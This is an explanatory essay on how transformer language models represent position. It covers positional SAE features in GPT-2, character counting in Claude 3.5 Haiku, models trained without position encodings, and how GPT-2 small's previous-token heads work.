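Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for other units to interpret. To find them, they can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction, together with the rule for when it is active, is called a feature.

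*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal note from 2024, examines the simplest possible case, the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before the first layer. Every vector there is one token vector plus one position vector, so it is possible to check all the combinations. The autoencoder has 24,576 features, and its training texts were 128 tokens long. The score for feature i is its highest average activation at any position:

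score(i) = maxₜ [ mean over all tokens of fᵢ(token, t) ]

Only about 50 features have a substantial score. Each is active over one range of positions, and its activation barely depends on the token. Each of the first few positions has its own feature, sometimes several, while later positions share features. This fits Yedidia's observation that the first position vectors are more widely spaced. Before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, a positional feature's activation is close to a sine wave along the text, with only one crest above zero within the 128 tokens.

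These ranges tell us more about the autoencoder than about GPT-2. At this point GPT-2 has only added a token vector and a position vector, and its position vectors lie on a mostly smooth curve with no sharp boundaries. The autoencoder's training discourages near-duplicate features, so the autoencoder covers the curve with a limited number of overlapping patches. OPT's positional neurons are better evidence that a model divides the text into ranges, because they are part of the model.

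The features also become unreliable beyond position 128. Positional features become active again as if the text had gone back to an earlier point, and some word features respond to the wrong words. A feature for arrows such as "->" responds to "leep" when it occurs late in the text. The reconstruction errors become larger than those from a random vector of similar length. Autoencoders for Pythia, a family of models with rotary encoding, do not seem to have this problem.

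### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Besides token position, a model sometimes needs to track position within a line. Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, and to predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters since the last line break. A table of position vectors can't provide that number, because it depends on the text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes it. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, using maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

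One way to describe how the model represents the character count is to use features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in the early layers that respond to this count. Each is active over a range, for example from about 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts.

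The second description is a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages, and in the first three the curve resembles a helix. When they rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone, the result closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Ten features are enough to describe 150 counts because a count between the peaks of two features appears as a mixture of both.

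Gurnee and colleagues also offer an explanation of the curve's ripples, and they mention GPT-2's position vectors as an early example of the same pattern. With 150 dimensions, each count could have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, but six dimensions are too few for this. The best approximation keeps only the slowest waves in the pattern of similarities, so the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they get further apart, then rises above it again. Oscillations can therefore be a side effect of fitting many distinguishable positions into a few dimensions, though this doesn't prove that GPT-2's helix arose in the same way.

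### How the heads estimate the count

An attention head takes a weighted average, and averaging token lengths does not give their total. The heads in Haiku's first layer estimate the total from which tokens they attend to. Each head has its own two numbers, s and r. For the first s tokens after a line break, the head attends to the line break, then it increasingly spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to r of them.

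A typical token is about four characters long. While the head attends to the line break, it adds a signal that corresponds to about 4s characters. Once it no longer attends to the line break, the current token must be at least s + r tokens into the line, and the signal corresponds to about 4(s + r) characters. The token vectors already contain information about each token's length, which the head uses to raise the estimate when the tokens it reads are longer than average and lower it when they are shorter. For the head L0H1, s is about 4 and r is at most about 8, so its signal moves from roughly 16 characters to roughly 48.

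A single head of this kind gives a crude estimate. The heads switch behavior at different distances from the line break, so the sum of their outputs is much more precise. Each first-layer head's output varies along a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads work similarly but can also read and refine the first layer's estimate.

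Later heads compare the count with the width of the line, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. The query and key matrices of these "boundary heads" rotate the two curves relative to each other, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This resembles the "look back N tokens" operation that readers proposed for GPT-2's helix, and Gurnee and colleagues found the rotation in the heads' weights. Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One of them alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

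### Testing whether the model uses the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the count from the residual stream in an early layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. No one has run such a specific test on the positional neurons in OPT and GPT-2.

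A second experiment changed the count instead of deleting it. The prompt had lines of up to 50 characters and stopped 42 characters into a line. The natural continuation, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needed ten more. At the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different one. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether the model predicted a line break. They report this experiment for a single prompt, so it gives less evidence than the ablation about how general the mechanism is.

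The third test used their account to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to "@@", a sensible place to restart a count. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt drew some of these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 pairs of characters to see whether any odd pair would do this. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mainly pairs common in code, such as ">>" and "||", and the disruption correlated with how much of the heads' attention the pair drew.

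Gurnee and colleagues do not determine how the model infers the line-width limit, an important step in the explanation. Lines of prose rarely fill the whole width, so the model has to use several earlier lines of different lengths. It might take the longest of them or average the most recent ones.

### The count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same count in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models of all sizes predicted 12 to 20 percent of the line breaks, while Pythia-410M, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64 percent. T-Tech suspects that training data matter more than model size here.

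The character count also tends to appear later than in Haiku. T-Tech fitted a linear probe at each layer, a regression that predicts the count from the residual stream. In Haiku, such a probe reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. In the seven open models, the best layer ranged from 3 to 18, with R² values from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B. Sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B contain features that are active in limited ranges of the count, with peaks spread over almost the whole line.

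T-Tech also measured how fast the curve turns in its first two principal components. In the three models with the clearest signal, one turn takes about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the test lines. The models may adapt the curve to the width of the text. The match could also come from the analysis, because the leading principal components of many smooth curves are waves that fit the length of the data. Repeating the measurement at several line widths could distinguish these explanations only if the analysed range stayed fixed.

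T-Tech's probes show where the count is available but not whether the models use it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports an ablation that tests this in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top three principal components of the count at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

The same researchers then used the curve as a training target. Their loss pulled the average vector for each count v towards a point on an ideal helix,

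(cos(2πv/P), sin(2πv/P), v/P)

where P is the number of characters per turn, and ignored the model's predictions. The average error on lines of up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, although the training lines were at most 150 characters wide. Ordinary training on the line breaks themselves lowered it to 4.6. When the prompt contained at least five example lines, the two methods differed by only about 0.4 characters.

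A neater helix cannot be the main reason for these gains. Ordinary training produced lower error than training on the curve, but it raised the R² of the activations' fit to the ideal curve only from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 for training on the curve. In the same study, transferring only the helix coordinates into the original model also barely helped, whereas patching other low-dimensional parts of the activations, or patching later layers, recovered much of the improvement from training on the curve. That training must therefore have changed more than the three coordinates it targeted, and the other changes appear to account for most of the benefit.

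## Position in models trained without any position encoding

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimate the character count from how their attention spreads over the text. NoPE transformers have to infer token positions in a similar way, because their only source of position information is the causal mask.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compared NoPE models with models that use learned position vectors, fixed vectors of sines and cosines, or ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. They trained models on Wikipedia articles in sequences of 512 tokens, and on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) for three model sizes.

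| Encoding | Wikipedia, 247M parameters | Pile, 125M parameters | Pile, 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 20.97 | 22.15 | 13.10 |
| Learned vectors | 20.42 | 22.04 | 13.05 |
| Sines and cosines | 20.16 | 21.49 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 19.94 | 12.51 |

On the Pile, the largest NoPE model's perplexity was only 0.05 higher than that of the model with learned position vectors. The gap on Wikipedia was larger, at 0.55, but Haviv and colleagues note that changing the random seed shifted a similar model's perplexity by up to 0.9 in earlier work. Seeds are unlikely to explain all of the difference, since NoPE came last in every comparison. ALiBi's lead over NoPE also grew with sequence length in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. A model can apparently do almost as well without position vectors, but it does worse than a model that is given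 relative distances.

To check that the causal mask was responsible, Haviv and colleagues trained a model without one to fill in missing words, as BERT does. Its perplexity was about 4 with any of the three position encodings and 147 with none. This kind of failure is expected because a transformer with neither a causal mask nor a position encoding is permutation equivariant.

### Reading position from the residual stream

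Haviv and colleagues then trained a probe for each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. Each probe was a small two-layer network that received one token's vector and predicted the token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The language model's weights stayed fixed. In the first layer of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers the vectors contained clear information about position, and by the middle of the network the probe was about as accurate as it was on the model with learned position vectors. In the last layers, position became harder to recover in every model.

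The probe's predictions were close to the true position early in the text and spread out later. This fits the positional neurons that Voita and colleagues found in a NoPE model, some of which indicate only whether a token is before or after a certain position.

To test whether a model trained without position encoding uses positional information, Haviv and colleagues chose a random token in each text, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured the model's loss on that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. This means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 128 if the loss is in bits, or about 1,100 if it is in natural-log units.

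The model clearly depends on word order. Haviv and colleagues conclude that it uses the positional information it acquires, but the shuffling test can't show whether it relies on absolute position or only on local order. Shuffling breaks up phrases, so a model that tracked only which tokens were next to each other would also do badly. Scrambled text is also unlike the training data, which could raise the loss on its own.

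### Counting with the BOS token

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that masked attention lets the model estimate how many tokens are available at each position, and therefore the position itself. A single head can do this if the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

Count the BOS token as t = 1, and suppose the head's query matrix is all zeros. Every attention score is then 0, so softmax gives each of the t available tokens a weight of 1/t. Suppose also that the head's value is 1 at the BOS token and 0 everywhere else. The output is

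output(t) = (1/t) × 1 + ((t − 1)/t) × 0 = 1/t

The output, 1/t, is 1 at t = 1, 0.1 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 100. The outputs at positions t and t + 1 differ by 1/(t(t + 1)), or roughly 1/t² for large t. This difference is 0.5 at the first token, about 0.009 at the tenth and about 0.0001 at the hundredth.

A later component that uses the position t has to recover it from 1/t, which magnifies any error by about t². An error of 0.0001 in the head's output shifts the estimate by a hundredth of a position at t = 10, by one position at t = 100 and by about 100 positions at t = 1,000. The estimate therefore becomes less precise later in the sequence, as the probes' predictions do.

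Heads that favour the BOS token can distinguish distant positions better than a head that spreads its attention evenly. If a head gives the BOS token A times the weight of any other token, its output at position t is A/(A + t − 1). With A = 100, this changes by about 0.0025 between t = 100 and t = 101, which is 25 times the change in the evenly spread head. Several heads with different values of A could cover different parts of the text, much as Haiku's first-layer heads switch at different distances from the line break. Resolution still gets worse with distance, because even the best choice of A gives a difference of only about 1/(4t) between neighbouring positions.

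The BOS token is essential to this method, because if every token had a value of 1, the head's output would be 1 at every position. A NoPE model can't count at all if its input is one token repeated with no BOS token in front. Every position starts with the same vector, and any weighted average of identical values gives the same result, so the vectors are still identical after the first layer. The same argument applies to every later layer. Ordinary text varies enough to avoid this extreme case, but without a BOS token the model still needs some other reference point to count from.

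The number format also imposes a limit. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats an attention head as a pair of running totals, one for the numerator of the weighted average and one for the denominator. With a fixed number of digits, small additions are eventually lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a total that should grow by one per token stops at 256.

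Nowak and colleagues prove that NoPE transformers of any depth, width or number of heads, with fixed weights and finite precision, cannot do modular counting on texts of every length. For example, such a model can't always determine whether a text has an even or odd number of tokens. The proof doesn't rule out accurate counting up to some maximum length, which is all a model with a limited context needs.

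### What the theorems prove about NoPE models

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) proves that a NoPE transformer can represent both absolute and relative position. Its theorem on absolute position states that some setting of the weights makes the first layer write every token's position into the residual stream, provided the text begins with a BOS token.

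*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) describes how the proof reserves three entries in each token's vector. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 only for the BOS token, and the third is 0 until the layer fills it with the token's position, t. A head that averages the second entry evenly over the available tokens would obtain 1/t, which the feed-forward network would then have to convert into t.

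The proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which Barbero and colleagues see as a practical limitation. The theorem guarantees that a sufficiently wide feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function, but the required width may be very large. For example, converting 1/t to t requires the network to compute the function 1/x. A ReLU network's output is made of straight segments, and because 1/x curves everywhere, each segment can pass through at most two of the required points. Getting 1,024 positions exactly right therefore takes at least 512 segments, though a rough estimate takes far fewer.

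The theorem on relative position assumes that the first layer has written the positions and that no later layer overwrites them. Any later attention layer can then have weights that make the score between positions n and m

score(n, m) = f(content) + g(n − m)

where f depends on the query's and key's content and g only on the distance. A simple case shows how. If the query contains the entries (n, 1) and the key contains (−1, m), their dot product is m − n, so the score falls steadily with distance, as in ALiBi.

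Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Kazemnejad and colleagues say it is unclear which mechanism training produces, so they examined trained models. They trained transformers with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as copying, addition and sorting. In most tasks, the training examples had lengths of up to 20 and the test examples up to 40. On the longer examples, NoPE matched or beat T5's relative bias, the best of the explicit encodings. T5's relative bias adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two tokens.

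They then compared attention patterns on SCAN, a dataset of simple commands such as "jump twice and run left". For each pair of models and each layer, they computed how much every head in one model differed from every head in the other and kept the smallest difference. NoPE's patterns were closest to those of T5's relative bias and furthest from those of rotary encoding and of fixed sines and cosines.

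Kazemnejad and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that training leads NoPE models towards relative position. Their caution is justified because the measure keeps only the smallest difference, so one well-matched pair of heads can make two layers look alike even if all their other heads differ. Two heads could also match because they respond to the same words. The comparison suggests similar behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the NoPE models computed positions in the way the theorems describe.

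### Similar vectors at nearby positions

In the adjacency account of Zuo and colleagues, masked attention tends to give positions 100 and 101 similar outputs because they average over almost the same tokens. Positions 100 and 500 have much less overlap in the tokens they average over. This account doesn't require a BOS token or a head that has learned to count.

The effect is easy to calculate for a head that attends evenly, if the tokens' values are orthogonal vectors of length 1. The outputs at positions s and t, with s before t, have s tokens in common. Their dot product is s × (1/s) × (1/t) = 1/t, and their lengths are 1/√s and 1/√t, so

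cosine similarity = (1/t) / (1/√(st)) = √(s/t)

The similarity is 0.95 between positions 10 and 11 and 0.71 between positions 10 and 20, but it is also 0.95 between positions 100 and 110. Like the count from the BOS token, this signal gets coarser later in the text, so the blurring that Haviv and colleagues saw in their probes doesn't favour either explanation.

Zuo and colleagues tested their account on six-layer NoPE models with 10.6 million parameters. They trained them on four tasks that require position information, such as adding three-digit numbers and reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier positions had the vector more similar to the current position's vector. For the token vectors, before any attention, the average proportion ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 across tasks. After one layer, it was at least 0.97 in untrained models and between 0.80 and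 0.95 in trained ones.

The pattern persisted across depths and widths but disappeared when the random initial weights were unusually large. This may be because large weights make heads concentrate on a few tokens, so neighbouring positions no longer necessarily average over most of the same tokens.

Training weakens the pattern. In the last layer, the scores were 0.99 or 1.00 in the untrained models but 0.76 to 0.85 in the trained ones. This supports the claim that the pattern is a by-product of masked attention, but doesn't show that trained models use it. The inputs in these tasks were also short, at most 22 tokens.

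Similarity also has difficulty explaining the probe results because it can indicate how far apart two positions are, but not where either one is. A head could use that distance when it compares a query with a key. But Haviv and colleagues' probe recovered each position from a single vector, so the vectors must change with position in a consistent way across texts, as they do if the model tracks the weight on a BOS token.

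Chi and colleagues had suggested another signal in 2023. As Zuo and colleagues describe it, the entries within a vector vary less at later positions because averaging over more tokens cancels more of the variation. If the values are independent, the variance of their average over t tokens is proportional to 1/t. Unlike similarity, this variance is different at each position, so it can identify the position.

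Zuo and colleagues found the variance signal less reliable than similarity in trained models. In the early layers of an untrained network, the vectors tended to shrink steadily along the text, but after training the order was much less regular. The last layer of one model trained to reverse digits even showed the opposite order. LayerNorm also obscures the signal by evening out the variance. Some of the signal could survive in the ratio of the token's own vector to the averaged part, since only the averaged part shrinks.

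These explanations are compatible because they all depend on later positions averaging over more tokens. A model could start training with the rough signals that random weights provide and then learn heads that count more precisely, but neither Haviv and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues tracked whether this happens during training.

### Can a NoPE model have a previous-token head?

Barbero and colleagues prove that a NoPE head cannot learn a previous-token pattern, yet Wang and Sato describe a three-layer NoPE transformer that contains a previous-token head. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because the heads have different inputs and different masks.

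Barbero and colleagues define the previous-token pattern strictly. For any ε greater than 0, the head must be able to give the previous token a weight above 1 − ε at every position up to some fixed length. Their counterexample is the text "BOS x x". The head receives the bare token vectors, so both copies of x have the same key. At the third position, the previous and current tokens must then get equal weight. BOS also takes some weight, so the previous token gets less than half.

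The same problem arises when no token repeats. Suppose one text contains "a b c" and another contains "b a c". At "c", a previous-token head has to favour "b" in the first text and "a" in the second. Without position information, each token's score is the same in both texts, so the head favours the same token each time. A first-layer NoPE head could still learn to attend from "York" to "New", and it might look like a weak previous-token head on ordinary text, but it couldn't reliably attend to the previous token in arbitrary text.

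In Wang and Sato's construction, the previous-token head is in the second layer. The first layer uses the BOS token to write each position into the residual stream, as in Kazemnejad and colleagues' theorem. This removes the tie in "BOS x x", because the two copies of x now have different vectors. In the second layer, every query is 1 and the key at position i is C × i, for some positive constant C. Each token's score is therefore C higher than the previous token's, and its attention weight is e^C times as large.

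That rule on its own would make every token attend to itself, since the current token has the highest position available. Wang and Sato avoid this with a strict mask, which lets position t attend only to positions 1 to t − 1. The previous token then has the highest score, and its weight is greater than 1 − e^(−C), or more than 0.993 when C = 5. The third layer uses the result for induction.

Even with the strict mask, a first-layer head can't reliably identify the previous token. In "BOS x x y", the head at "y" can attend to both copies of "x" but not to itself, and it can't tell the copies apart. A previous-token head needs information from an earlier layer. The strict mask just lets that head use a particularly simple rule, which is to choose the latest position available.

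With the ordinary causal mask, the second-layer head needs a score that peaks one step before the current token. It could get one if the first layer's feed-forward network also wrote the square of each position. A query of (2C(t − 1), −C) and a key of (i, i²) give

score(t, i) = C(t − 1)² − C(i − (t − 1))²

The attention score is highest at i = t − 1 and lower by C at the positions on either side. With C = 5, the previous token gets a weight of about 0.987. Wang and Sato don't need this version, but it shows that their result doesn't fundamentally depend on the unusual mask.

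Barbero and colleagues' proof that a NoPE head cannot be a previous-token head covers a single head that reads token vectors directly. They say they make no claim about several layers together. The result still matters for real models because they found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where a NoPE model could not have one.

Wang and Sato's result applies to a model with a BOS token, a first layer that recovers exact positions, and a strict mask in the second layer. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Recovering exact positions is also a demanding requirement. If the first layer computes them with a head that spreads its attention evenly, the outputs at the 1,000th and 1,001st tokens differ by only about one millionth. A larger error could reverse the order of two neighbouring positions, making the second-layer head attend to the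 wrong token.

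## How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

An attention head in GPT-2 could look for the previous token by using the preceding position's vector as its query, as in the look-back calculation for the helix. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) sketches this method as the first step of a two-layer attention model. It gives only a weak signal, because neighbouring vectors on a slow helix are so similar.

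In August 2023, Yedidia followed up *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* by investigating how previous-token heads in GPT-2 small work. The experiments suggest they don't use this method. Several early heads favour recent tokens and avoid the current one, which leaves the previous token as the most recent candidate. A later head, L4H11, then seems to combine their results into a much sharper pattern.

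### Blurring the position vectors

Yedidia first replaced the position vectors with averages over groups of 10 consecutive positions, so that positions 40 to 49, for example, all had the same vector. A head that relied on these vectors alone could not have told the previous token from the others in its group, but GPT-2's output hardly changed. Groups of 5 or 20 also made little difference, and performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

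One of the prompts contained a long series of requests to repeat a quoted string. When the last string was "apple orange", the model gave "apple" or a variant of it a probability above 99 percent as the first word of the reply. When Yedidia swapped the two words, "orange" was just as probable. The model could still distinguish the order of the words, although two adjacent tokens usually had the same position vector.

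The main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also kept their attention patterns. Yedidia later posted plots for all 144 heads and said, after a quick look, that the averaging made little difference to most of them but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7. Both are in the first layer, so no earlier head could have restored the lost detail.

### Rebuilding the order from the mask

Yedidia proposes that the causal mask restores the order of the tokens. As in a NoPE model, a first-layer head that attends evenly gives neighbouring positions slightly different outputs, even if their position vectors are the same. Later heads could use these small differences to tell the positions apart.

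Some first-layer heads would provide a stronger signal. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies six whose attention to earlier tokens decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. In such a head, each new token moves the average about 2 percent of the way toward its own value, no matter how late in the text it comes. This might also explain why groups of 50 or 100 cause trouble. Towards the end of a long group, the average is already close to the group's shared vector, so its positional part almost stops changing.

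To test whether L4H11 depends on earlier layers, Yedidia prevented every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, even though the original position vectors were intact. L4H11 therefore depends on information that earlier heads move from the previous token. The test doesn't show which heads move it or whether it concerns the token's content or position, because the intervention affected all 48 heads in those layers and blocked both kinds of information. Blocking attention to the token two places back would have been a useful control.

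Song and Zhong estimated the positional component by averaging over texts. Yedidia instead gave GPT-2 a text of 1,024 identical tokens and subtracted the average vector at each layer. The choice of token made almost no difference.

By layer 2, the positional component forms a different helix. Its three main directions span nearly the same subspace as the original's, with angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees between the two, but the helix follows a different path through that space. A layer 2 head tuned to the original position vectors would get the position wrong. This is why blurring the table can leave L2H2 unharmed, provided the first two layers rebuild enough detail.

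### Sixty-nine heads, and one that stands apart

Yedidia next averaged each head's attention weights at every distance from the current token. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token had the highest average. This is a loose definition of a previous-token head, because a head could meet it while giving most of its attention to other tokens.

Ranking the heads by sharpness separates them more clearly. L4H11 scored 0.01 (lower is sharper), followed by L5H6 at 0.18. L2H2 and L3H3 both scored 0.33, and the other seven heads in the published list ranged from 0.43 to 0.52.

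It is slightly unclear what these scores mean. Yedidia defines the score as the second-highest average divided by the highest, so 0.33 would mean that the previous token gets three times as much attention as the second-highest. But Yedidia also says that L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined, which would be right if 0.33 were the share of attention going elsewhere. L4H11 is far sharper than the other heads on either reading.

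Common word pairs such as "New York" could also inflate the count, but testing on random tokens would remove this effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, used random tokens to check its account of induction.

*Positional kernels of attention heads* also separates position from content, but does so by averaging each head's keys at each position over about 500 texts, which largely cancels differences between words. It then computes the attention these averages would produce. In GPT-2 small, patterns concentrated on nearby tokens are common in layers 2 to 4, while layer 1 has more heads that attend broadly. This fits Yedidia's proposed sequence, in which broad heads supply the signals that more local heads then use. The method is only a heuristic after the first layer, because later keys can contain positional information that depends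 on the text.

### A rising score and a penalty for matching tokens

The attention scores of L2H2, before the mask and softmax, show how an early head can find the previous token. Near the current position, later tokens get higher scores, but the current token's score is much lower than this trend predicts. Without that exception, the head would attend most to the current token, because the mask removes every token after it.

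Yedidia attributes this dip to a penalty on tokens that match the current one. The mask rules out future tokens and the penalty rules out the current token, so the previous token has the highest remaining score.

Suppose a head's score for the token at position s, as seen from position t, is

score(t, s) = s − 4 × match(t, s)

where match is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. At the last word of "she fed the small dog", the scores and softmax weights are:

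| | she | fed | the | small | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The previous token, "small", gets 62 percent of the attention, close to the two-thirds that Yedidia reports for L2H2 and L3H3. Without the penalty, "dog" would get 64 percent and "small" 23 percent.

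The method fails when the same token occurs twice in a row. At the second "that" in "we all knew that that", the penalty applies to both copies, so the five scores are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The head gives 59 percent of its attention to "knew", two places back, and only 3 percent to the previous token. A matching token further back does no harm, because lowering its score leaves more attention for the previous token.

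GPT-2 small makes a similar mistake. L4H11's otherwise clean attention pattern has a blip where a token repeats, which Yedidia attributes to the penalty. This is also evidence that the head recognises the current token by its content, because a penalty based on position would distinguish between two copies of the same word.

Other heads in GPT-2 raise the score when tokens match. Kamoda and colleagues found that L0H1 gives especially high scores to tokens identical to the current one. They calculated this from the token vectors and the head's query and key weights, without running the model on any text. A single head can therefore learn to match tokens, though L2H2 seems to use a match to lower the score.

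Yedidia found the dip at the current token in six early heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. The list is not meant to be exhaustive.

### Reading along the helix

Yedidia's plots suggest that L2H2 reads the positional component with a query that points along the helix's tangent rather than towards the target position. With such a query, the score keeps rising as the position moves forward past the target.

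Ignore the helix's climb for a moment and consider a circle of radius 1 that completes one turn every 500 positions. Each position advances by an angle w = 2π/500. If c is the target position, the two kinds of query give

towards the point: score(s) = cos(w(s − c))

along the tangent: score(s) = sin(w(s − c))

In the first case, the target scores 1 and each neighbour scores cos(w), a difference of about 0.00008. In the second, the target scores 0 and the next position scores sin(w), a difference of about 0.013. The difference is about 160 times as large with the tangent because a short step around a circle is almost entirely along the tangent and hardly at all towards the centre.

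The difference matters because the residual stream also contains token vectors and the outputs of earlier layers, which, according to Yedidia, leak into the directions that encode position. To create a difference of 1 between neighbouring scores, as in the worked example, a head has to multiply the tangent reading by about 80 or the point reading by about 12,700. A stray contribution of 0.001 would then change the score by 0.08 in the first case and by 12.7 in the second, enough to overwhelm the positional signal.

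The period of 500 is only an illustration. With one turn every 20 positions, the tangent's advantage falls to a factor of about 6.

Tangent reading also gives high scores to some distant tokens. On the circle of 500 positions, the score falls over the first 125 tokens back from the target, then rises to its maximum 375 tokens back, which would draw attention away from the previous token. The head therefore needs another signal that favours recent positions, and the climb of the helix could provide one. If the climb added somewhat more than 0.003 to the score for each later position, in the units of the circle, the previous token would score higher than the distant peak.

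Kamoda and colleagues split each attention score in GPT-2 into six parts, based on the contributions of the token vectors, the position vectors and the query bias. In L0H1 and L0H7, two heads in the first layer, the part that combines the query bias with the earlier token's position vector rises almost steadily with that token's position. The part that compares the two position vectors rises and falls in a wave. When the researchers added these two parts and applied softmax at position 500, nearly all the weight went to nearby tokens and the wave almost disappeared.

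On real text, L0H7 showed a similar preference for the nearest tokens. Position alone did not predict the behaviour of L0H1 because the comparison between tokens was too strong. Kamoda and colleagues did not analyse L2H2 or L3H3, so their result supports only the first half of Yedidia's explanation, that GPT-2 can learn scores that rise towards the current token. It doesn't test the penalty on the current token itself.

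### L4H11 as an aggregator

The scores of L4H11 differ in that they don't dip at the current token, and the previous token scores distinctly higher than its neighbours. Yedidia argues that a head can directly raise the score of a token that matches the current one, but not the score of the previous token. L4H11 must therefore be using information from earlier layers, and Yedidia describes it as an aggregator of the six early heads.

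The argument does not hold for all attention heads. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines L0H3, a head in a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Without the token vectors, the head's score is highest for the previous token, and the current token and the token two places back are roughly tied for second. After softmax, almost all of the head's attention goes to the previous token. L0H3 is in the first layer, so it does this without input from earlier heads.

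A second averaging experiment gives better evidence about L4H11. Yedidia averaged the positional component in groups of ten just before a chosen head, leaving earlier layers unaffected. Averaging before L2H2 severely damaged its pattern, but averaging before L4H11 had little effect. L2H2 evidently needs fine positional detail at its own layer, while L4H11 can use information that earlier heads have extracted.

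The content of that information is less clear. Yedidia estimated the positional component from repeated tokens, where every earlier token matches the current one. The penalty then lowers all the scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output, so a head like L2H2 should attend mainly to the current token. The estimate can therefore miss position signals that these heads copy from the previous token in ordinary text, and the averaging would leave those signals in place. L4H11 might use the copied token, its copied position, or both.

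L4H11 could plausibly find the previous token by matching a copy of its information to the source. In "she fed the small dog", the early heads copy information mostly from "small" to "dog". L4H11's query at "dog" could then contain traces of "small" and match the key at "small". If six heads each used the weights in the table, their combined contribution would be 3.7 from "small" and 1.4 from "the". If L4H11 doubled these values and used them as attention scores, "small" would get about 110 times as much attention as "the".

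This arithmetic shows how a head could produce a sharp pattern from several weaker ones, though Yedidia did not trace such a calculation through the model's weights. The arithmetic also suggests why L4H11 still has trouble with repeated tokens. Combining heads can cancel mistakes that differ between them, but all six use the same penalty, so they tend to fail in the same place.

Ablating the six heads separately and together, then measuring L4H11's attention, would test for the aggregator directly. Yedidia's experiments show that L4H11 depends on earlier layers, but not that it depends on these heads.

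### The turtle and the pirate

Yedidia also tested whether later parts of the model use L4H11's output. The prompt again asked for repeated strings. The last string was "ninja turtle pirate", and the reply had reached "ninja". GPT-2 normally gave "turtle" a 99 percent probability of coming next. Yedidia changed L4H11's attention pattern so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65 percent and that of "turtle" fell to 26 percent.

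One would expect this if an induction head later in the model attends to the token that followed "ninja" earlier in the text, because the false information from L4H11 makes "pirate" look like that token. The change in the prediction is also specific, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

However, changing L4H11's pattern without doubling its output made little difference. Yedidia suspects that later heads still receive correct information from the early previous-token heads, so L4H11's false signal has to be strong enough to outweigh it. The result shows that L4H11 can influence copying, but not that copying normally depends on it. Yedidia does not report the effect of doubling the output without changing the pattern.

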